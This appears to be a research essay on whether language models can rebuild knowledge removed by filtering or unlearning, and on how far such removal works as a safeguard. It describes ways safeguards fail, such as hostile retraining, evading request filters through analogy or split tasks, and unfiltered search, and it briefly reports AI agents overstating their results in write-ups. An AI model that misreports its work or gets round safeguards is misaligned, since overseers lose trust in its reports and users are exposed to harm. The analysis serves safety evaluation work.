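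The strict score requires exactly the right equation. When it designed its own experiments, GPT-6 Astra found 16.7 percent of the altered recent relations and 1.7 percent of the altered classical laws. With only four measurements, none of the nine models found any altered classical law. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a familiar law keeps a model from accepting a changed version of it. That is plausible, but they altered the two collections by different methods, which may explain some of the difference.

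The strict score understates how much Astra learned. For predictions on new inputs, Zhao and colleagues use

S = 1 / (1 + average error)

Each score depends on the error divided by the permitted tolerance, so a perfect equation scores 1 and one that is off by exactly the tolerance scores 0.5. On unaltered recent relations, Astra averaged 0.319 with no measurements, 0.912 with four, and 0.998 with its own experiments. Nearly half of its failures came from not recovering the exact equation. The strongest models tended to fit a polynomial to the data, and a polynomial can predict very well over the tested range without having the form of the true law. When given eight measurements on altered recent relations, Astra got all its predictions within tolerance in 65.3 percent of runs.

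Models did much better when they only had to choose between two equations. In that version, the prompt supplied both the real relation g and the altered one g′, combined as

G = (1 − s) g + s g′

and the model had to find out whether s was 0 or 1. One measurement at a point where the two relations disagree settles it, because s = (G − g)/(g′ − g). Astra solved over 95 percent of these tasks for recent relations after a single experiment. Most of the difficulty is in thinking of the right equation, and here somebody else had done that.

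### Proofs that nobody had written

An open mathematical problem is a cleaner test than a disguised one, since no solution exists for the model to remember. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so they are much more spread out at a typical moment than when they are most focused. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension.

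According to a Chinese news report, 杨's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), the key to the proof was a new auxiliary equation that the model constructed. The report says OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and, the next day, a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It also says the result settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which mathematicians had proved in three dimensions only in 2025.

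The same announcement included a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each variable to true or false. It says that in the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists widely believed this, and according to 杨, hundreds of papers took it as a premise. The model therefore reached a conclusion that most of the relevant literature assumed to be wrong. A model can evidently override its prior beliefs, at least when it finds a proof against them.

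These results rule out the view that language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange what they have read. They are weaker evidence that a model could rebuild a subject missing from its training, because the models in these cases could draw on decades of partial results, related theorems and failed attempts. Yang's proposed test would take away much of that help by removing a theorem's whole forget-closure, meaning everything that leads to it. A filtered model is in a similar position, because it has lost the literature on the subject as well as the answer. Companies also have little reason to announce the problems their models failed to solve, so a list of successes doesn't show how often such attempts work.

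### Reinventing a training method

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test closer to ordinary research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe asking AI agents to invent a way of training language models that would match a recent human method. The comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper. They could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The researchers compared the gains:

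share recovered = (gain from the agent's method) / (gain from the human method)

If the human method raised a score from 50 to 70, for example, an agent that reached 53 would have recovered 15 percent of that gain. The highest share any agent recovered was 15 percent. In the full report of the same name, Owen (2026) attributes that result to GPT-5.6 Sol and reports that Claude Fable 5 recovered 2 percent. Both agents overstated their results in their write-ups.

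Missing knowledge explains only part of this shortfall. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Inventing the method and making it work in an experiment are separate difficulties. A published method is also a hard standard to match, since it is usually one success among many human attempts, most of which go unreported.

Owen and Bye acknowledge that AI can already do software engineering and improve a given score. The 15 percent result is therefore weak evidence that a model couldn't rebuild a practical skill that a developer had removed. The result concerns a new research idea in one field, and the models had to find an idea as good as a human team's, not just one that worked.

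### Whether checking explains the difference

Models have done best in mathematics, where a proof can be checked without observing anything new. The advantage of a check is easy to calculate. Suppose a model has a small probability p of producing a right answer on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With a perfect check, the probability of having at least one confirmed answer after n attempts is

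1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that a single answer is right, is one in a thousand, then 5,000 attempts have over a 99 percent chance of producing at least one right answer. The user needs a check to pick it out from the thousands of wrong ones.

The formula also shows that if p is zero, no number of attempts helps, because checking can only select among the ideas a model produces. A model that has never seen the two names behind the Caro-Kann, a chess opening, has almost no chance of producing them, even though an encyclopedia would confirm them.

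Cost matters as well. If a check costs a hundredth of a cent, 5,000 attempts cost 50 cents, but if it takes a ten-dollar training run, they cost $50,000. The cases vary a great deal in this respect:

| Task | Available check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing conjecture (OpenAI) | Proof, checked by computer | Solved in every dimension |
| Altered recent relations (Zhao and colleagues) | Simulated experiments | Astra found the exact equation in 16.7% of runs |
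| New training method (Owen and Bye) | Costly training runs | At most 15% of the human method's gain |
| Decay World (Zhang) | The model's own review | 0 of 15 runs passed |
| Python from old text (Levine and colleagues) | Tests applied after the model had finished | Very short programs only |

The order in the table fits the explanation but can't establish it. The models differ in strength, and talkie would fail at programming whatever checks it had. OpenAI may have used far more computation on its proofs than Zhang used on Decay World. Failed attempts at a theorem go unpublished, while benchmark scores include every failure. A good check is also not enough by itself, since many conjectures remain open even though a computer could check a proof of any of them.

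A comparison within one study avoids most of these problems. Zhao and colleagues tested Astra on the same recent relations with and without measurements, and its prediction score rose from 0.319 without them to 0.998 with them. Neither the model's strength nor the tasks changed, so this is good evidence that access to observations matters. But a measurement both gives information about the law and tests whether a guess is right, and the comparison doesn't separate these two effects. They are more distinct in a proof, where the checker only tests whether a step is valid.

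Not every model benefits from running its own experiments. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact equation for 20.8 percent of unaltered recent relations when given four measurements, but only 6.9 percent when it had to design the experiments itself. A weaker model can test the wrong things or stop too early. Scores have risen on ARC-AGI-3, where players discover the rules of a game by acting, which suggests that newer models use feedback better.

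Some of the success that people credit to easy checking may be due to derivability, meaning that the answer already follows from what the reasoner knows and can look up. The two tend to occur together, because any answer that can be verified without new observations must be derivable. Theorems are examples, as is a working decoder for a known cipher. Finding such an answer may still take decades, but it requires no new observations. An altered law of physics doesn't follow from anything the model knows, so the model can learn it only from measurements, however well it reasons.

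Reasoning from existing knowledge can produce some new ideas in science as well as in mathematics. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examines eight cases in which physicists introduced a new concept into particle physics, and finds that in four of them no measurement forced the idea. For example, physicists proposed the charm quark because certain reactions would cancel out if it existed. They knew that the Higgs boson, or something like it, had to appear below a certain energy, because otherwise the theory would give impossible probabilities. Experiments later confirmed both predictions. A model with the theory but no laboratory could in principle have made the same arguments.

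It could not have worked out everything that way. Physicists reasoned their way to much of the structure and to an upper limit on the Higgs mass, but they had to build an accelerator to find the actual value. The comparison between the solar system and the atom similarly gave much of the structure but left the numbers to be measured.

### Two proposed limits on discovery

Two papers from November 2026 argue that training data limit what a model can discover. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) bases its limit on facts that appear exactly once in training, which it calls monofacts. The idea comes from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed, in which a larger share of items seen only once means a higher estimate. For example, if a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of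 their species on the list, the estimated chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 percent.

In the same way, a high share of monofacts, written μ, indicates that many true statements are missing from the training data. A model that matches the distribution of its data will put about that much probability on statements it has never seen. Some of these are plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true, and the rest are almost certainly false. The expected probability that the model produces a discovery then has a ceiling:

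expected discovery ≤ β (μ + calibration error + sampling error)

The calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. With μ = 0.2, β = 0.5 and no errors, at most 10 percent of the model's output would be discoveries. Discovery also comes with mistakes, since if a fifth of the plausible candidates a model proposes are true, it will produce four false ones for each true one.

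Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two models, with 12 and 20 billion parameters, to predict the formulas of new materials and to propose small edits that would give a DNA sequence a specified measured activity. In both fields, models trained on a higher share of rare examples recovered more of the held-out answers. Models made more discoveries when allowed to reason more, but the pattern stayed the same. Models trained only on the DNA task did much worse at materials than models trained on materials, and the share of rare examples in the DNA data made no difference to how well they did.

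These experiments are careful, and one of them rules out the simpler explanation that rare examples merely make the data more varied. But the theorem leaves out the kind of result that models have recently achieved. It calls a statement "obvious", and not a possible discovery, if the training data already settle whether it is true. Any mathematical theorem follows from axioms that are in every mathematical model's training data, so by this definition the local smoothing conjecture was obvious during the 35 years when nobody could prove it. In a footnote, Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that a model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial equations. Algebra is enough to confirm the counterexample once it is found.

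The theorem also concerns the probability of a discovery in one attempt, so a system that makes thousands of attempts and checks each one can succeed even if that probability is tiny. The theorem's ceiling rises with calibration error, so it barely constrains a model whose later training has moved its probabilities far from those of its original data. Rewarding a model for correct proofs is likely to have this effect. The limit is more relevant where proposals are hard to check, as with a new material that somebody has to make and measure.

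Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, make a much stronger claim. They say that a language model can't reliably perform a task if any one of the following is true:

- The answer lies outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples.
- The task requires causal reasoning that the correlations in the training data don't contain.
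- The task concerns theories, events or measurements that became available only after training.

Kimuya and colleagues argue that no increase in model size or training data can overcome this limit. Their argument depends on the assumption that models only interpolate, filling in gaps between known examples. But a rule learned from examples can apply outside their range. Weighted averages of the numbers 1 to 10 never exceed 10, yet someone who has learned from those numbers to add 5 can also add 5 to 11. The convex hull argument can't show whether a model has learned the rule or only the examples, so this has to be tested by experiment.

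The third condition conflicts directly with the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which became available only after the model's training. Kimuya and colleagues allow that a language model joined to a symbolic system or a physical simulator might cross the horizon. A defender could say that a model working with a proof checker is such a combination. That would save the claim but remove most of its practical importance, since developers routinely give models such tools.

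Their own experiment tests something narrower. They asked a GPT-5.2-class model to write a program to generate measurements from a short-circuited circuit protected by diodes, then compared the results with real measurements. The model computed one quantity exactly from another, so its data obeyed Ohm's law to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms. In the real data, the discrepancy was about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms because voltage and current sensors make independent errors. Even when given a full description of the procedure, the model put all the voltages in the wrong range.

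A test of one circuit and one class of model can't establish a limit on all language models, and the model might have corrected its program if it could have compared it with a few real readings. The failure still shows what reasoning lacks. The noise of a particular sensor on a particular day doesn't follow from the laws of electricity, and a model couldn't infer it by analogy with another circuit. Kimuya and colleagues are right that a model can't deduce the results of measurements nobody has made, but they wrongly treat theories and theorems as if they were measurements too.

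## What this means for knowledge removal as a safeguard

A developer who has removed a subject from a model can seldom support the claim that the model doesn't know it. The claims the developer can support, to customers and regulators, depend on how the knowledge might come back.

### What a developer can claim

| Way back | Claim a developer can support | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
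| Residual knowledge, after filtering | The model never trained on the documents the filter caught | Documents the filter missed |
| Residual knowledge, after unlearning | The knowledge did not return in the tests listed | A recovery method nobody tried |
| Deduction | No chain of kept facts that the developer found leads to the removed ones | A longer chain, or a rule that is only usually right |
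| Analogy | This model, with these tools and this much time to reason, did no better than guessing | A stronger model, a better tool or more time |
| Outside supply | None from removal alone | A user who pastes in the material |

A developer's claim that it filtered dangerous knowledge out of the training text stays true whatever users do later, but it doesn't show what the model can work out. A claim that the model can't rebuild that knowledge by analogy is a test result, and it goes out of date. If a model can't get from the French Defence to the Caro-Kann this year, its successor may do so from the same training text. A regulator who accepts a claim about analogy should ask for a new test whenever the developer adds tools or training.

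Bogen and colleagues point out that a law might require a company to remove certain data from training, or only to keep it out of a model's answers. They cite a 2019 case in which the European Union's highest court required Google to hide some search results from users in the Union, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. If a model can infer what the deleted documents contained, a rule about training data would do little to keep that information out of its answers.

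They advise regulators to define reasonable best efforts for each field and judge companies by the steps they take. They doubt that the technology will improve much soon, and warn against hoping for a model that can do "everything but X". A personal computer can run a fraudster's program as well as a playwright's, and nobody has found a reliable way to build one that runs only the playwright's. Best efforts is a sensible standard for copyright, where a court can award damages for an occasional failure, but it is less reassuring where a single failure could do enormous harm.

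### Official and expert positions

In 2024 the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* listed help with weapons and cyberattacks among the abilities that unlearning could help remove, but warned that the methods often fail. It said that an unlearned model should ideally not show the unwanted behaviour even when people try to extract the knowledge, prompt it in foreign languages or train it a little further. These conditions mostly test whether hidden knowledge resurfaces, so a model could meet all of them and still work out the removed knowledge when given time to reason.

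Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They describe unlearning as a targeted way to suppress harmful abilities, but say it can break down under pressure and damage other abilities. They consider filtering more promising, especially for broad areas of knowledge.

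A second international document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), came out of a May 2026 conference and has over 100 contributors. It ranks careful selection of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a model after release, but says researchers don't yet understand which abilities this works for.

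Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be only one part of a broader safety framework. Casper and colleagues go further and doubt whether developers can make models resistant enough to later training to meaningfully hinder misuse.

The groups overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Apart from the one by Bogen and colleagues, four documents from 2025 and 2026 take these positions. Stephen Casper worked on all four, and Yoshua Bengio worked on three. The confidence in filtering also depends heavily on one experiment. Both international documents cite a finding from *Deep Ignorance* that filtering protected a model against harmful retraining about ten times as well as safeguards added after training. That finding is about relearning, so it provides very little evidence on whether a model can rebuild removed knowledge by analogy.

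### What it costs to block inference

Developers lose almost nothing by removing some kinds of dangerous knowledge. No developer gains anything from having weapons instructions in the training text, which is why the *Singapore Consensus* suggests that competing companies share filters for such material.

The cost rises when the developer also wants to stop the model from inferring the subject, because harmless premises then have to go too. Hiding one fact about the Ross family took two of the four harmless facts around it. The last few premises can be the most expensive. Wang and colleagues' scores for Qwen give a rough price, if one divides the loss of unchanged nearby answers by the gain in broken chains, first for the minimum cut and then for the remaining supporting facts:

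(0.948 − 0.891) / (0.883 − 0.555) ≈ 0.17 for the cut

(0.891 − 0.613) / (0.947 − 0.883) ≈ 4.3 for the rest

The second step was about 1/25 as efficient at adding protection. One model and one set of novels can't establish a general figure, but a developer who insists on blocking every way to rebuild the removed knowledge should expect a similar drop in efficiency.

Removing knowledge does the most harm where the same skill is both dangerous and useful. A bank that asks a model to check its payment software wants it to find the flaws a thief would use, and the model can't do that if it can't work out how a theft would happen. Barez and colleagues add that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws in new settings. Removal could then make software less secure, including software the model writes.

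Kimi K3.1 Pro could still do most of Moonshot's hacking test after the company removed material on attacks, and the company would have had to cut general programming material to go further. Filtering removed more of the unwanted ability from the protein models, with almost no loss of their other abilities.

If filtering works best against whole areas of knowledge, a developer has to give up the most knowledge to get the most lasting protection. That would be acceptable for many products. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that people commonly ask chatbots for simple facts, summaries and ideas, which don't need the most intelligent model available. A company could serve those users with a weaker or narrower model, which would also have less to reason from. The loss is harder to accept in general-purpose models, which are sold on their ability to cover every subject.

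Developers can't settle the forget set in one pass. According to Barez and colleagues, they often need several rounds of unlearning because harmful abilities keep turning up in forms that nobody had listed. Each round adds to the damage that earlier rounds did to the model.

### Models that the developer hosts

A company that runs a model on its own computers can combine removal with other checks. It can screen requests and answers, monitor the model's written reasoning, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Barez and colleagues point out that details of a security flaw may be essential to one person and dangerous in the hands of another. Removal applies to both, but a company that knows its customers can try to tell such users apart and treat them differently.

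Bengio and colleagues call this layering defence in depth. If removal fails against 30 percent of harmful requests and an answer filter misses 10 percent, and the two failures are independent, then only 3 percent get through:

0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03

If a model can rebuild removed knowledge by analogy, the requests that get round removal may also get round a request filter. The filter checks for signs of the forbidden subject, and a conversation that works towards it by analogy may contain none. For example, someone could ask about pawn support and the French Defence for an hour without mentioning the Caro-Kann. An answer filter has a better chance, because the forbidden conclusion has to appear eventually, unless the user splits the task into harmless-looking parts and assembles the answers elsewhere.

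The filter also has to recognise what it is meant to stop. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a company that removes Spiderman from an image generator and then screens the generated pictures for him. The screening program must have learned what Spiderman looks like, so the system as a whole still contains the knowledge. That is tolerable in a hosted system, where users can't reach the filter directly.

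Removal would also be one of the few safeguards left if thieves copied a hosted model's weights. The company's filters and monitors would stay on its servers, but removal changes the weights, so the copy would keep it. Bengio and colleagues warn that such theft is possible, though they knew of no confirmed case by December 2025.

### Open-weight models

Users of an open-weight model can switch off any filter that comes with it. The developer can't see what they do, withdraw copies they have downloaded, or make them install a corrected version. Removal therefore has to work without other safeguards, whatever further training other people give the model.

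Defences have a poor record of withstanding hostile retraining. Researchers who propose a new defence often report that it withstands retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams tested such defences, the best held out for only several hundred training steps. Filtering the training data holds out for longer, though the extra steps needed to overcome it take an attacker little compute.

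Later training can weaken knowledge removal even when no one intends it to. Someone may train an open-weight model on ordinary mathematics and programming to improve its reasoning, and a model that reasons better can do more with the knowledge it kept. The largest filtered protein model improved on viruses after training only on other organisms' proteins. A test on release day can therefore understate what the model will be able to do a year later, after more training.

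Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can at least test how dangerous others could make it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this in 2025 with its open-weight model, gpt-oss. The company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and gave it web browsing for the biology part. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

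This is the right kind of test, since it covers later training and, in biology, outside supply. It is also rare, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a hostile retraining test before release. Its weakness is that it compares the new model with models that already exist. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds to what is already available, and caution that small additions accumulate. If each release raised the risk by 3 percent over the one before, ten releases would raise it by about 34 percent (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34), even though each increase had looked acceptable.

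Casper and colleagues also discuss releasing a model in stages, with limited access before anyone can download the weights. A staged release would suit the problem of rebuilding, because the developer could still act if outsiders found that the model could work out a removed subject.

### Models that can search

Many models can now search the web. If the web covers a subject well, removing knowledge of it may only delay a model by the time it takes to look the answer up.

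Complex tasks might be harder for a model that doesn't know the subject, even with a search tool. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, because they know the right terms and can tell a good source from a bad one. Casper and colleagues think the same could be true of language models, but they knew of no direct test on large models. Such a test would give the same search tool to a model that knows the subject and one that doesn't, and compare how well they do realistic tasks.

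Search could also make analogy more dependable by supplying the facts a model needs to check its guesses. A model that guesses from the French Defence that 1...c6 is a sensible reply can search for the move, find the opening's name, and learn that the bishop isn't shut in as it is in the French. An evaluation that tests reasoning and search separately would miss this interaction.

The company that hosts a model can filter search results before the model reads them, but anyone can attach an unfiltered search tool to an open-weight model. Circuit breaking can help when the dangerous information is supplied to the model, but further training can undo this protection. Casper and colleagues say that building safeguards that withstand both search and retraining is an unsolved problem.

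### Why a partial barrier can still matter

Removal could still be a partial barrier even if, as Shumailov and colleagues argue, it can't be sufficient. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or the motive to strip safeguards from an open-weight model. They expect even a modest obstacle, such as a hosting site taking down a dangerous copy, to stop many casual misusers, though determined ones will find it elsewhere. The *Singapore Consensus* similarly notes that people still jailbreak every leading model, but that developers have greatly increased the effort it takes.

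The errors in analogical reasoning strengthen the case for removing knowledge as a safeguard. Suppose a filtered model says that the Caro-Kann, a chess opening, is solid, prepares a push to d5 and shuts in a bishop. A strong player will notice that the last claim is wrong, but a beginner will believe all three. Rebuilt knowledge is therefore less useful to unskilled people, who are the ones removal is meant to stop. This protection is weaker when a tool can check the claims, as a chess program can, and strongest when checking them takes a laboratory or years of experience.

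This argument still needs to be tested. The *Singapore Consensus* gives priority to uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. An informative study of removal would give novices and specialists either the full model or the one with the subject removed, and have them attempt a harmless task of similar difficulty. If removal held back the novices much more than the specialists, the case for a partial barrier would be strong.

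Some defences don't depend on what a model knows. One example in the *Singapore Consensus* is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from a model, a book or a colleague. Its contributors want more such defences because they don't think anyone can rely on prevention alone once a model's weights are public.

### What an evaluation should report

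Barez and colleagues list five qualities of a good unlearning method. It should work on reworded material, leave other abilities intact, run efficiently, resist attacks and resist relearning. A method could have all five and still leave a model able to rebuild the removed subject. They address this possibility separately by asking evaluators to check whether a model can regain a lost ability indirectly, for instance by combining basic programming concepts, and whether its remaining knowledge is harmful in combination.

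A report that a regulator could use would contain at least these results:

| Test | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Direct questions, in several wordings | Whether the model still produces the material when asked |
| Indirect questions, with room to write out reasoning | Whether it can reach the material by inference |
| The same questions with relevant documents or a search tool | How much protection is left once the information is within reach |
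| The same questions after further training, both harmless and hostile | Whether the removal would last in an open-weight model |
| Questions on neighbouring harmless subjects | What the removal cost |
| All of these on a model that never saw the material | How much of any success is residue |

The last row is the one that developers are most likely to leave out, because it means training another model. Without it, nobody can tell rebuilding from residual knowledge. With it, a simple subtraction separates them. Let U be the unlearned model's score, N the score of the model that never saw the material, and g the score for guessing:

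U − g = (U − N) + (N − g)

Suppose guessing scores 25 percent on questions about the Caro-Kann, the unlearned model scores 58, and a model trained without the opening scores 40. Of the unlearned model's 33 points above guessing, 18 suggest residual knowledge, which a better unlearning method might remove. The other 15 suggest rebuilding, which no unlearning method aimed only at the Caro-Kann would prevent.

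The subtraction is only approximate. Documents that slipped past the filter raise N, and an unlearning method that damages the model's reasoning lowers U, possibly below N. Training also involves chance. Bogen and colleagues note that two models trained on identical data can give quite different answers, so an evaluator should train several reference models and report the spread. The report should also state what counted as "the material", since a different definition gives a different N.

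Training several large models for one evaluation is expensive, and publishing detailed results about a hazardous subject could help people who want to cause harm. Researchers can ease both problems by studying a harmless subject instead, such as a chess opening, a family of ciphers, a branch of medicine or an episode in the history of physics. They can then work at a scale they can afford and publish their full results.

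A stand-in has to depend on the same kinds of knowledge as the real subject. Chess openings follow largely from the rules, so a model's success at rebuilding one is little evidence that it could rebuild a subject that rests on laboratory measurements. A good test would use a stand-in that mixes knowledge derived from rules with knowledge from measurement, in roughly the same proportion as the hazardous field, and would score the two separately. Even with a good stand-in, Bogen and colleagues warn that evaluating a method for one field is a separate task, so specialists would still have to test the real subject in private before a release and publish only the scores.

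Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved. They want to know when this happens, how much data it takes and of what quality, and how the answer changes as models grow. Stand-ins could also help here. Researchers would start to answer the question by training a series of models of increasing size without the same harmless subject and giving each model room to reason.
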